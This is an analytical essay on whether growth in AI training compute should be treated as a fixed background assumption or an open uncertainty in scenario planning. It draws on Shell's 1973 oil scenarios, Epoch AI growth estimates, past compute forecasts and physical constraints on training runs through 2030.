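# Continued growth in AI computing power: fixed background or open question for scenario builders

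## Predetermined elements and critical uncertainties in scenario planning

In scenario planning, planners prepare for an uncertain future by writing a small group of contrasting accounts of how events might unfold, called a scenario set, and checking their plans against each account. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the method to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took it into business in the 1970s. People now write scenario sets about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they must decide early whether to let computing power, or compute, keep growing in every scenario, as fixed background, or to let it grow fast in some scenarios and slow down in others.

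The same choice arises outside the AI industry. Selin (2025), in *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns*, gives the example of an electricity company planning for demand from AI. If its managers assume that more efficient chips will hold down energy use, they may build too little. If they assume that AI's demand for power has almost no limit, they may expand aggressively. Selin asks which of these assumptions the company should treat as certain and which it should leave open.

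AI scenarios most often track training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Current models are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

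Developers have kept increasing training compute because the results have been unusually regular. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase has cut prediction error by a roughly constant proportion, provided that the model and its data grew together, and models with lower error have tended to do better at useful tasks. Developers and their competitors could therefore estimate how much a larger training run would reduce error before paying for it. This gives companies a strong motive to keep buying compute but does not guarantee that they will, a difference that scenario planners describe with the terms "predetermined element" and "critical uncertainty".

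### The two categories

Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, gave the standard definition of predetermined elements in *Scenarios* (1985). They are events "that have already occurred (or that almost certainly will occur)" but whose consequences are still to come. His example is a flood. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen and that the river runs downhill through those towns can predict this.

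The definition covers events that have already occurred and, in a parenthesis, events that "almost certainly will occur." Events of the second kind are high-probability forecasts rather than matters of record. Burt and Wright (2006), in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, quote the definition in their abstract without the parenthesis, which makes it much stricter. Some future growth in compute would meet even the strict version, because companies have already bought the chips. Most of the growth that scenario writers assume for later years could qualify only as almost certain, because nobody has yet made the decisions behind it.

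Wack thought that planners always have some predetermined elements to work with but seldom enough for a single forecast. Critical uncertainties deserve just as much attention, and scenarios should differ on them. A critical uncertainty has a large effect on the outcome that the scenarios are about and could go more than one way within the period they cover. The choice between two neighbouring sites for a data centre may be undecided, but it makes little difference to AI worldwide, so scenarios need not differ on it. Population ageing can transform a pension system, but it is largely predictable decades ahead, so it belongs in every scenario.

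It is hard to judge whether growth in AI computing power is predetermined or uncertain, because people easily mistake their own confidence for a fact about the world. Selin, drawing on decades of practice, observes that one member of a planning team may find inevitable what another finds deeply uncertain. A vote won't resolve that kind of disagreement about compute, so the team has to examine what would make the growth continue.

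### Where predetermined elements come from

The consulting firm McKinsey drew up a useful list in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* has four kinds of "predetermined outcome", its name for much the same idea:

- Demography. The people who will retire in twenty years are already alive, so the size and age structure of a population are among the few highly predictable parts of the future. Changes in longevity add some doubt at the margin.
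- Economic action and reaction. When demand for a good shoots up, its price rises. The higher price puts off buyers and draws in new supply, and then demand, the price or both come down. McKinsey's example is an oil price that more than doubled and then sank back by as much.
- The reversal of unsustainable trends, under the motto "Trees don't grow to the sky". Railways and radio were real innovations, and both led to investment bubbles.
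- Scheduled events that lie just beyond the usual planning horizon. US lenders sold a peak volume of adjustable-rate mortgages in 2005 and 2006, with low rates for the first three years. Anyone who checked the dates could have seen a wave of higher payments coming in 2008.

McKinsey does not include a steady upward trend among its four kinds of predetermined elements, though it accepts that a well-developed trend can have inevitable consequences. Population is the only trend among the four that a planner may more or less extend, because the births have already happened. McKinsey advises planners to expect a break in market and investment trends.

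McKinsey also suggests projecting the trend at least 25 years ahead and asking how long it could last. A quantity that doubles every year grows about 33 million-fold in that time, a figure one can doubt without knowing anything about chips. The test can show that a trend must stop but not when, which limits its use for scenarios ending around 2030. McKinsey acknowledges this limit in the case of finance. The sector cannot take a growing share of the economy forever, but nobody knew at what share it would stop. McKinsey therefore recommended including at least one scenario in which the growth ends sooner rather than later. By the same reasoning, the eventual end of growth in AI computing power is predetermined, and its date is a critical uncertainty.

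Steady trends look more certain than they are, partly because forecasts that extend them are usually right. Wack pointed out that forecasts are right more often than not, because the world often changes little from one year to the next, and he considered them dangerous for that reason. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had followed the best-known US economic forecasters since 1970. They did quite well for more than half of the period but made large errors on four occasions, three of them around recessions. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. A long run of accurate extrapolations is evidence that the conditions behind a trend have held so far, but only weak evidence that they will continue to hold, so planners have to examine those conditions separately.

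### Oil before the 1973 crisis

Shell's experience is the hardest test of these ideas because its planners had to decide how to treat a growth trend that had rarely fallen short of expectations. According to Wack, oil had the steadiest growth of all major industries before 1973. BP figures compiled by the Earth Policy Institute support this for production. World output rose every year from 1965 to 1973, from 32 million to 58 million barrels a day, or close to 8% a year.

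From 1965 Shell used a planning system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that this record would continue. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, dates the company's first scenario exercise to 1967. That year Wack and a fellow planner, Ted Newland, took part in a study at the Hudson Institute in the United States to test whether a "growth forever" idea was viable.

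The planners took growth in oil demand as nearly given. In the United States, domestic oil production had peaked, and natural gas production had levelled off in 1972 because regulation held down the price. Coal producers were not expanding because everyone expected nuclear power to take over, but the nuclear plants were late. Any extra energy therefore had to come from imported oil. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its demand for oil by some 20%. The planners concluded that only something close to a lasting worldwide depression could slow the growth in demand for Middle Eastern oil enough to prevent much higher prices.

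Then they asked who would supply it. This was the decisive step, and they took it one country at a time.

Iran could expect its reserves to grow for about five years, while the industry found more oil than it pumped, and then to fall. In every scenario, the number of years they would last at current output dropped steeply. A government in that position would do better to raise prices, and perhaps curb production, than to keep expanding output. Saudi Arabia had the opposite problem. By the oil companies' logic, it should have been producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but this would have earned the state far more than it could usefully spend. Oil in the ground looked like a better asset than money in a bank, which would lose value to inflation and devaluation. When the planners sorted the exporters by size of reserves and ability to absorb revenue, they found no country with plenty of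 both, so none had both the means and the motive to produce what the demand forecasts required.

In September 1972 the planners presented the result to Shell's top management as two families of scenarios. In one family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when an existing price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the other, enough energy somehow became available. The planners included the second family to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. Its best-known scenario was "three miracles", in which supply grew so much that nothing had to change.

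The first miracle was geological. The scenario needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all of them. (If the finds had been independent, the probability of success in just four provinces would have been below 1%.) The second miracle was political, since every major producer would have to happily deplete its one great resource to suit consumers, and bank the money. The third was luck, because with no spare capacity the world would have to get through the whole period without a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand.

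By 1973 Wack's team regarded the disruption as predetermined. It expected prices to rise rapidly during the decade and producers to hold back output for political reasons. The team did not claim to know when this would start, how high prices would go or how governments would react, and it drew up two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. The embargo came in the autumn of 1973.

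Shell's scenarios were poor at predicting the size of the oil price rise. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist a year later, had earlier guessed $10 to $12 and writes that the actual rise was in line with expectations. Few people acted on the scenarios, either. By Wack's own estimate, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were preparing for a disruption in the months after the 1972 presentations. *Ghost in a Shell* treats much of the scenarios' later fame as myth-making that grew out of Wack's articles. Our account of the case comes mainly from Wack, who led the work. I think the case is valuable more for its reasoning, which anyone can check, than for Shell's reputation for foresight.

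### Growth as a premise and growth as a conclusion

The oil industry kept expecting growth after the shock. Wack reproduced a forecast of world oil demand that a major oil company made in 1978, five years after the embargo. By 1984 demand was far below the bottom of the forecast range. Wack did not name the company, but he described it as well respected and said it spent more than most on studying its future environment. World consumption fell from 63.1 million barrels a day in 1980 to 59.8 million in 1984, according to the US Department of Energy, whose series may not match the one in the forecast. According to the BP figures, world production in 1984 was 58 million barrels a day, the same as in 1973. If production had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have passed 130 million.

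Economic reactions explain much of this. Expensive oil gave consumers a reason to use less, and recessions cut demand further. The 1978 forecasters had some excuse, because a second large price rise followed the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. But by 1978 the first rise was five years old, and it was still changing cars, boilers and factories. Jefferson, a critical former colleague of Wack and Newland at Shell, writes that the two planners failed to prepare soon enough for the consequences of the later collapse in oil prices.

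Shell's planners used growth as a premise in 1972, whereas the 1978 forecast reached it as a conclusion. The planners supposed that demand would keep rising and asked what that would require and from whom. The answer undermined their premise, and by 1973 they were warning Shell's refiners and marketers, "You are about to become a low-growth industry", because oil consumption in industrial countries would now rise more slowly than national income.

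A scenario builder can treat compute as Shell's planners treated oil demand, by assuming that it keeps growing, listing what that growth requires, and asking whether each supplier has both the means and the motive to provide it. If the requirements are as implausible as the three miracles, growth cannot be treated as background. If they are ordinary business, the case for calling growth a predetermined element is stronger than the trend line alone could make it. The oil case does not imply that compute must run short, because Wack's exporters had an interest in selling less as the price rose, whereas a chip maker facing higher prices normally wants to sell more, even if new factories take years.

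### What later scholars made of the idea

Predetermined elements have had little study despite the concept's famous origin. Burt and Wright complained in 2006 that the concept received scant attention, and Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, still found a lack of empirical research on Wack's contribution. Burt and Wright tied predetermined elements to "underlying systemic structures", meaning the lasting relations among actors and factors that drive change. This idea fits the oil case better than the Ganges analogy does, because the disruption followed from how reserves, revenues and import needs fitted together, and no single event in 1972 corresponded to the rainfall.

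Futurescreening (2015), summarising Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons's study of Wack's private papers, reports that planners uncover the true uncertainties by identifying the predetermined elements. Chermack and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of the field, hold that planners can "at best, predict some elements of the future" and never its overall shape. That view allows for fixed elements, but each one needs to be justified separately.

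Selin also recommends looking for certainties at the end of the process, by checking what stays the same across the finished scenarios. With compute, this could easily go wrong, since growth may be the same in every scenario only because the writers assumed it.

### Three tests

The flood and the oil crisis suggest three questions to put to any candidate for a predetermined element.

An outcome is predetermined when its cause has already happened, as a flood is once the rain has fallen. By 1972 American oil production had peaked and Japan had industrialised, and no later decision could change either fact. Growth in oil demand was not predetermined, because it depended on cheap and plentiful supply, which producers had to provide afresh each year. Chips already running in data centres are a predetermined element, but next year's budget for chips remains uncertain, however reliably past budgets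 have risen.

Another test is whether anyone can still reverse the trend. Nobody can send a river back uphill, but the Saudi government could in principle have chosen to pump 24 million barrels a day, and planners were confident it wouldn't because of how they read its interests. Many economic certainties depend on similar judgments. Selin notes that what looks inevitable often lasts because powerful people benefit from it, and advises planners to ask who has a stake in the present arrangement and how long their power is likely to last. For compute, that means identifying the companies, investors and governments that could halt the growth, and working out what they would lose by doing so.

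Whether something counts as predetermined depends on the period being considered. A planner can use rain on the upper Ganges to forecast conditions at Benares for about a week. Selin notes that what is certain over a short horizon may be uncertain over a longer one. A new government can overturn a regulatory timetable, but not a generational change. A half-built data centre is good evidence of computing capacity in the year it is due to open, but much weaker evidence of capacity five years later, when its chips may need replacing and somebody will have to decide again whether to pay.

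## What is growing, how fast, and how earlier forecasts fared

People use "compute growth" to mean at least five different quantities, which have been growing at very different speeds. Applying one quantity's growth rate to another can give a result that is off by a factor of ten or more within four years. Nearly all the measurements come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

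### Five measures of growth

Training compute has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for the largest language models at 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate is based on models that were among the five largest when they were released, so it describes the leading group.

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew by roughly 6x, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowing statistically significant and suggests that buyers may have been between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. All of these growth figures are uncertain because most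 sellers do not disclose how many chips they ship. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes its numbers as estimates, "often with significant uncertainty".

Chips last for years, so each quarter's sales add to the compute stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the running total of sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the usual unit for comparing chips and data centres. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, shows total computing power growing by about 2.3x a year since 2019. If sales levelled off, the stock would keep rising until owners retired old chips as fast as they installed new ones. A scenario in which compute keeps growing can therefore include a bad slump for chip makers.

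Individual laboratories' spending on compute has grown faster than chip sales. Anthropic's is rising by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for 18 November 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Chip performance per dollar has also risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a laboratory that got the full benefit would turn 4x the spending into about 6x the compute. Much of that compute goes to serving users and running experiments, however, so a laboratory's spending can grow quickly while its largest model stays the same size.

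The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to a figure dated 11 June 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 it was the same company's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million. The largest future site that Epoch AI tracks is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Doubling every seven months would require 6 million by then, so growth will slow unless somebody builds a larger site than any now on the list.

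| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest language models | 5x | 5.2 months | since 2020 | November 2026 |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4x | 6 months | since 2023 | November 2026 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3x | 7 months | since August 2024 | June 2026 |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3x | about 7.5 months | recent years | November 2026 |
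| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | since 2024 | November 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5x | 1.7 years | since 2023 | November 2026 |

Differences in yearly growth rates compound into large gaps within a few years. The trend is 5x a year for training compute and 2.5x for chip sales, and growth would be roughly 1.4x a year if budgets stopped rising and only the chips improved. Over four years, these rates would multiply compute by 625, 39 and about 4, respectively. A developer that trained a model with 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026 would reach about 6 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030 at the fastest rate and 4 × 10²⁷ at the slowest. The statement "training compute continues to grow through 2030" would be true at all three rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the training compute trend is 4x to 6x a year, which compounds to between 256x and about 1,300x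 over four years.

Most of the 5x growth rate comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the largest models has grown 3.5x a year, and multiplying that by the yearly gain in performance per dollar gives a little over 5x. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest. The extra money bought more chips to run in parallel and longer training runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to the longer runs. In Wack's terms, then, most of the trend comes from budgets that somebody had to approve each time, and only a minor part from steady hardware improvement.

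In *37*, a podcast episode on forecasting AI, the institute's director, Jaime Sevilla, offered host Daniel Filan two guesses about why such a deliberate process has produced such steady growth. He said he had no authoritative answer. One guess is that developers learn how to train at each size before they risk money on the next, since a very large run that fails is very expensive. The other is that better methods and chips arrive every year, so a developer that attempts a giant run too early wastes money that would have gone further later. Both guesses describe caution, which would hold growth to a moderate pace but would not force anyone to keep it going.

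### How researchers estimate training compute

Developers used to publish the size of their training runs. Leading companies now mostly withhold it, partly because disclosure would help their competitors, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to do so.

The preferred method is to count the operations. The rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments used in training, then by six. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each fragment, so only the active ones should be counted. Using a headline figure of several trillion parameters can therefore lead to an overestimate.

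When the design is secret but something is known about the hardware, researchers multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and by each chip's peak speed. They then scale the result down, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. Running 25,000 of them at peak speed for 95 days would give 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and at a third of peak speed the total is about 2 × 10²⁵.

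The last resort is to infer compute from test scores. Researchers take models whose training compute is known, fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, and use it to infer the unknown model's compute from its score. Using these estimates to study how compute affects performance would be circular, so the institute advises leaving them out of such studies. The method also overestimates compute when a developer trains more efficiently than the rest. Sevilla told Filan that his team had used both hardware and test scores for Google's Gemini Ultra. The two estimates roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but he still thought the answer could be wrong by a factor of five.

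The database labels each estimate by its uncertainty. With 90% confidence, a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. If compute grows 5x a year, an error of 3x equals eight months of growth, and an error of 31x equals more than two years. The GPT-4 estimate is labelled "speculative". The overall trend is more certain than any single estimate because the errors partly cancel across dozens of models. They cancel less if they are all in the same direction, which is a real risk for recent years because most of the leading developers stopped disclosing at about the same time.

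A disclosure in December 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on how well Anthropic's models predict text. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out an accompanying statement that the models had, for the most part, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less". The figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied that he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now had to cut that to perhaps a quarter. His old guess fell outside the "confident" band but comfortably inside the "likely" one, which suggests that the wide bands are about right.

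Two conventions also affect the trend. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, but chips can perform many more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so part of the growth reflects a switch to less precise arithmetic. The database also dates each model by its public release, because outsiders seldom know when training began. Sevilla thought the models companies were testing internally could be two to four times larger than the ones on sale. Holding a model back for six months moves its point on the graph as much as changing its size by more than 2x.

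### The largest known training run

For most of the year after July 2025, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and still listed it as the largest in mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken it since. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* about figures that *The New York Times* published in October 2026, reports that OpenAI used nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations to train GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice the Grok 4 estimate, but the ranking is not certain because both numbers have error bands.

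Larger runs may be under way or already finished. Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). Musk's company had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In November he was estimating another two or three months, and the model had not appeared by early December.

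A training compute record that stands for a year is, on its own, weaker evidence against a steady trend than it might seem. Records have always come in jumps, and a developer that gets far ahead of the trend will hold the record while others catch up. Since the 5x rate describes the top five models, it can continue through a year with no new record.

The size of the next jump is more informative, and it suggests that growth has slowed. At 5x a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute would have reached nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra used about a quarter of that. Starting from GPT-4 avoids giving too much weight to Grok 4, which may have been unusually large for its date. Training compute rose from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026, a factor of 50 in about three and a half years, or roughly 3x a year. Both endpoints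 are rough, but growth of 5x a year would have meant a factor of about 280. An average that starts in 2020 responds slowly to such a change because it still includes the rapid early years.

The number of very large models is another check on earlier forecasts. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations, and extrapolating from the trend gave around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic, one of the most successful developers of 2026, can have contributed only a few, because it said that most of its models that year did not pass that mark. Nesov pointed out that the statement covers only "most" of them, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic had expected its models to grow faster. Early in 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 was below 10²⁶ and that future models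 would be "much bigger", in a correction that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Even the 2026 models that stayed below 10²⁶ may well have been bigger than Sonnet 3.7.

Even if the trend holds, the largest model in any particular year can be several times above or below it. A scenario that depends on a 10²⁹ FLOP model in a given year therefore requires much more than a correct growth rate.

### Why very large models paused

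OpenAI had made each of its main GPT models roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. To continue this pattern, GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI instead used less compute to pretrain it than it had used for GPT-4.5, an earlier and larger model that had disappointed many people. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Commentators took the decrease as a sign that scaling was over. The publication Transformer collected other explanations that autumn, with different implications for future growth.

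One explanation is a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The company would have had to use about half its chips for three months while also serving hundreds of millions of users, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible". The earlier pace of a hundredfold increase every two years was also very demanding, since it requires ten times more compute each year. Over three years, the same increase requires just under five times more each year, which You considered ambitious but feasible.

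Another is that developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. In 2025 they put compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For a time this improved models about as much as a much larger pretraining run would have, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Laboratories were also spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to another giant run. Grok 4 seemed to support this approach, since it had used more pretraining than any other model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that its makers had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

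The chip shortage explains early 2025 well but later periods less well. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025) that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the time it had taken to train GPT-4 once. Combined into one run, they would use about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than any training run is known to have used even a year later. SpaceXAI had the world's largest data centre in 2026 and rented part of its capacity to a competitor. According to 新智元, a filing with US regulators describes an agreement to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia chips. By then several companies had enough hardware to train a much larger model but found better uses for it.

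This difference matters for forecasting because a shortage ends when the chips arrive, and the old trend can then resume or even catch up, while a choice lasts as long as the alternatives bring better returns. The argument for a resumption is that the easy gains from reinforcement learning were running out. Researchers at Epoch AI had warned that it could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year, because it was becoming about as expensive as pretraining. You predicted that a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would not appear until 2027, and GPT-6 Astra arrived a little earlier than that, if most of its training compute went to pretraining. More recently, Anthropic voluntarily put off a large pretraining run until January 2027 as part of its proposals for slowing AI development, rather than because of chips or returns. Nesov guesses that the run will use around 1.5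 × 10²⁷ operations.

### Forecasts made from 2018 to 2022

People have been extrapolating this trend, and doubting it, since 2018. Nearly all of them expected more growth, and their large errors were about how fast it would be.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely read measurement of the trend, *AI and Compute*, in May 2018. They compared the largest training runs from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Compute had grown about 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or more than 11x a year. They argued that hardware budgets were still small compared with the world's total spending on computers, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but they did not predict that it would last.

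The 3.4-month doubling trend had more or less stopped already. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 in 2020 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. Had the trend continued, the increase over those two and a half years would have been more than 500-fold. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend implied growth of about 500,000-fold since AlphaGo Zero, and the actual figure was a little over 100. A scenario that treated OpenAI's rate as fixed background would have overstated the compute used for the largest model of 2023 by a factor of several thousand.

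The error came as much from the sample as from later events. A trend fitted to a few record-breaking projects depends heavily on the last one, and AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time. In 2022, Sevilla and five colleagues measured the trend again in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using more than a hundred models. They found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, or 4x a year, and that estimate has held up well.

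Ryan Carey replied to OpenAI within two months in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, an article for the research project AI Impacts that asked how long anyone could afford the trend. Chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to offset a tenfold increase in compute every year, so the cost of the largest training run had to rise almost as fast as its size. Carey concluded that, unless the economy changed drastically, the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much governments or companies would spend and how quickly computing became cheaper. This put the end between early 2022 and 2028.

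Carey's range was correct as an upper limit but too generous as a guide to timing, because the 3.4-month doubling ended well before developers reached any budget limit. Like Shell's planners, Carey worked out what continued growth would require. His conclusion was sound for that growth rate, but it did not rule out slower growth. At 5x a year, costs take considerably longer to reach the same ceiling, and developers were still increasing their budgets eight years after his article.

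In her 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a model that would transform the economy. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double roughly every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of the output of the largest national economy. This was a bold assumption at the time, when the largest runs cost millions of dollars.

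Cotra's forecast for 2025 was close, though slightly high. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations cost about $700 million, and her forecast missed that by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Her later path is harder to judge, since only one year of it has passed. She assumed costs would double every two years, or grow 1.4x a year, far below the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI measures for training costs. Yet her figure for 2026, about $1.4 billion, matches what GPT-6 Astra would have cost at the same H100 prices. Newer chips should have made it cheaper. Her assumption has so far predicted costs better than the long-run trend has, but it will prove much too low by 2030 if growth returns to that trend.

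Filan recalled that *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story of the coming years, put the best model of 2024 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is the same as the estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released to users in February 2024. Filan called the match "kind of freaky". The forecast was good, although the estimate it matched could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

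By January 2022, the OpenAI trend's recent record no longer supported its reputation. In the CSET paper *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Micah Musser showed that if the trend continued, the largest model would cost more than the entire US economy's output before the end of the decade. They named three obstacles to continued growth, which were the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of making huge numbers of processors work together without communication bottlenecks. They thought the trend could last at most a few more years and that the slowdown might already have begun. Progress, they argued, would have to come more from better algorithms and less from computing power.

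Lohn and Musser were right about the 3.4-month doubling. All three obstacles they named also appeared later, and chip supply and the difficulty of spreading a run across several sites both feature in accounts of the 2025 pause. But readers who took the paper to mean that the era of ever-larger training runs was nearly over would have badly underestimated later growth. The largest language model at the time, Megatron-Turing NLG, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Five years after its release, the record was roughly a thousand times higher, or about 4x growth a year.

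## Whether growth through 2030 is physically possible

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) quantified obstacles like the ones Lohn and Musser named. It estimated the largest training run that each of four physical constraints would allow, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

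Growth of 4x a year from the largest models of 2024 would also have led to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030. If GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁷, reaching that figure requires another 200-fold increase in a little over four years, or about 3.5x a year. Growth of roughly 3x a year, the pace since GPT-4, would lead to about 10²⁹.

A training run needs electricity, chips and data, and its steps have to fit into a limited time. A run of a given size is feasible if all four constraints allow it, so the tightest one sets the maximum size. Epoch AI gave each constraint a range that it thought 80% likely to contain the true value.

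| Constraint | Largest run it allows in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1x to 10x |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5x to 25x |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3x to 1,000x |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 15x to 500x |

Three of the four ranges start below 2 × 10²⁹. For power, that figure is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the range is symmetrical, power constraints alone would leave such a run with roughly a 50% chance of being possible. That is weaker than the "very likely possible" in Epoch AI's introduction. However, Epoch AI deliberately made the conservative assumption that power supply would not grow beyond what utilities and analysts were already forecasting.

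### Power

Chips need electricity to run, so the power supply limits how many can work on one model at once. Converting gigawatts (GW) to FLOP takes four steps, shown here for 5 GW. That is enough power for about five million US homes, and it is the size of a data center campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing in 2024.

1. An H100 draws 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling raise this to about 1,700 watts, so 5 GW can run 2.9 million H100s.
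2. Epoch AI expects chips in 2030 to do about four times as much work per watt. The same supply then runs the equivalent of about 12 million H100s.
3. Each H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format than the 16-bit one common in 2024. At 40% of peak speed, the whole system performs about 9 × 10²¹ operations a second.
4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.6 million seconds and so reaches about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 300 days reaches about 2.4 × 10²⁹.

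Epoch AI also estimated future power needs by scaling up from a past training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, longer runs by a factor of 3, and 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

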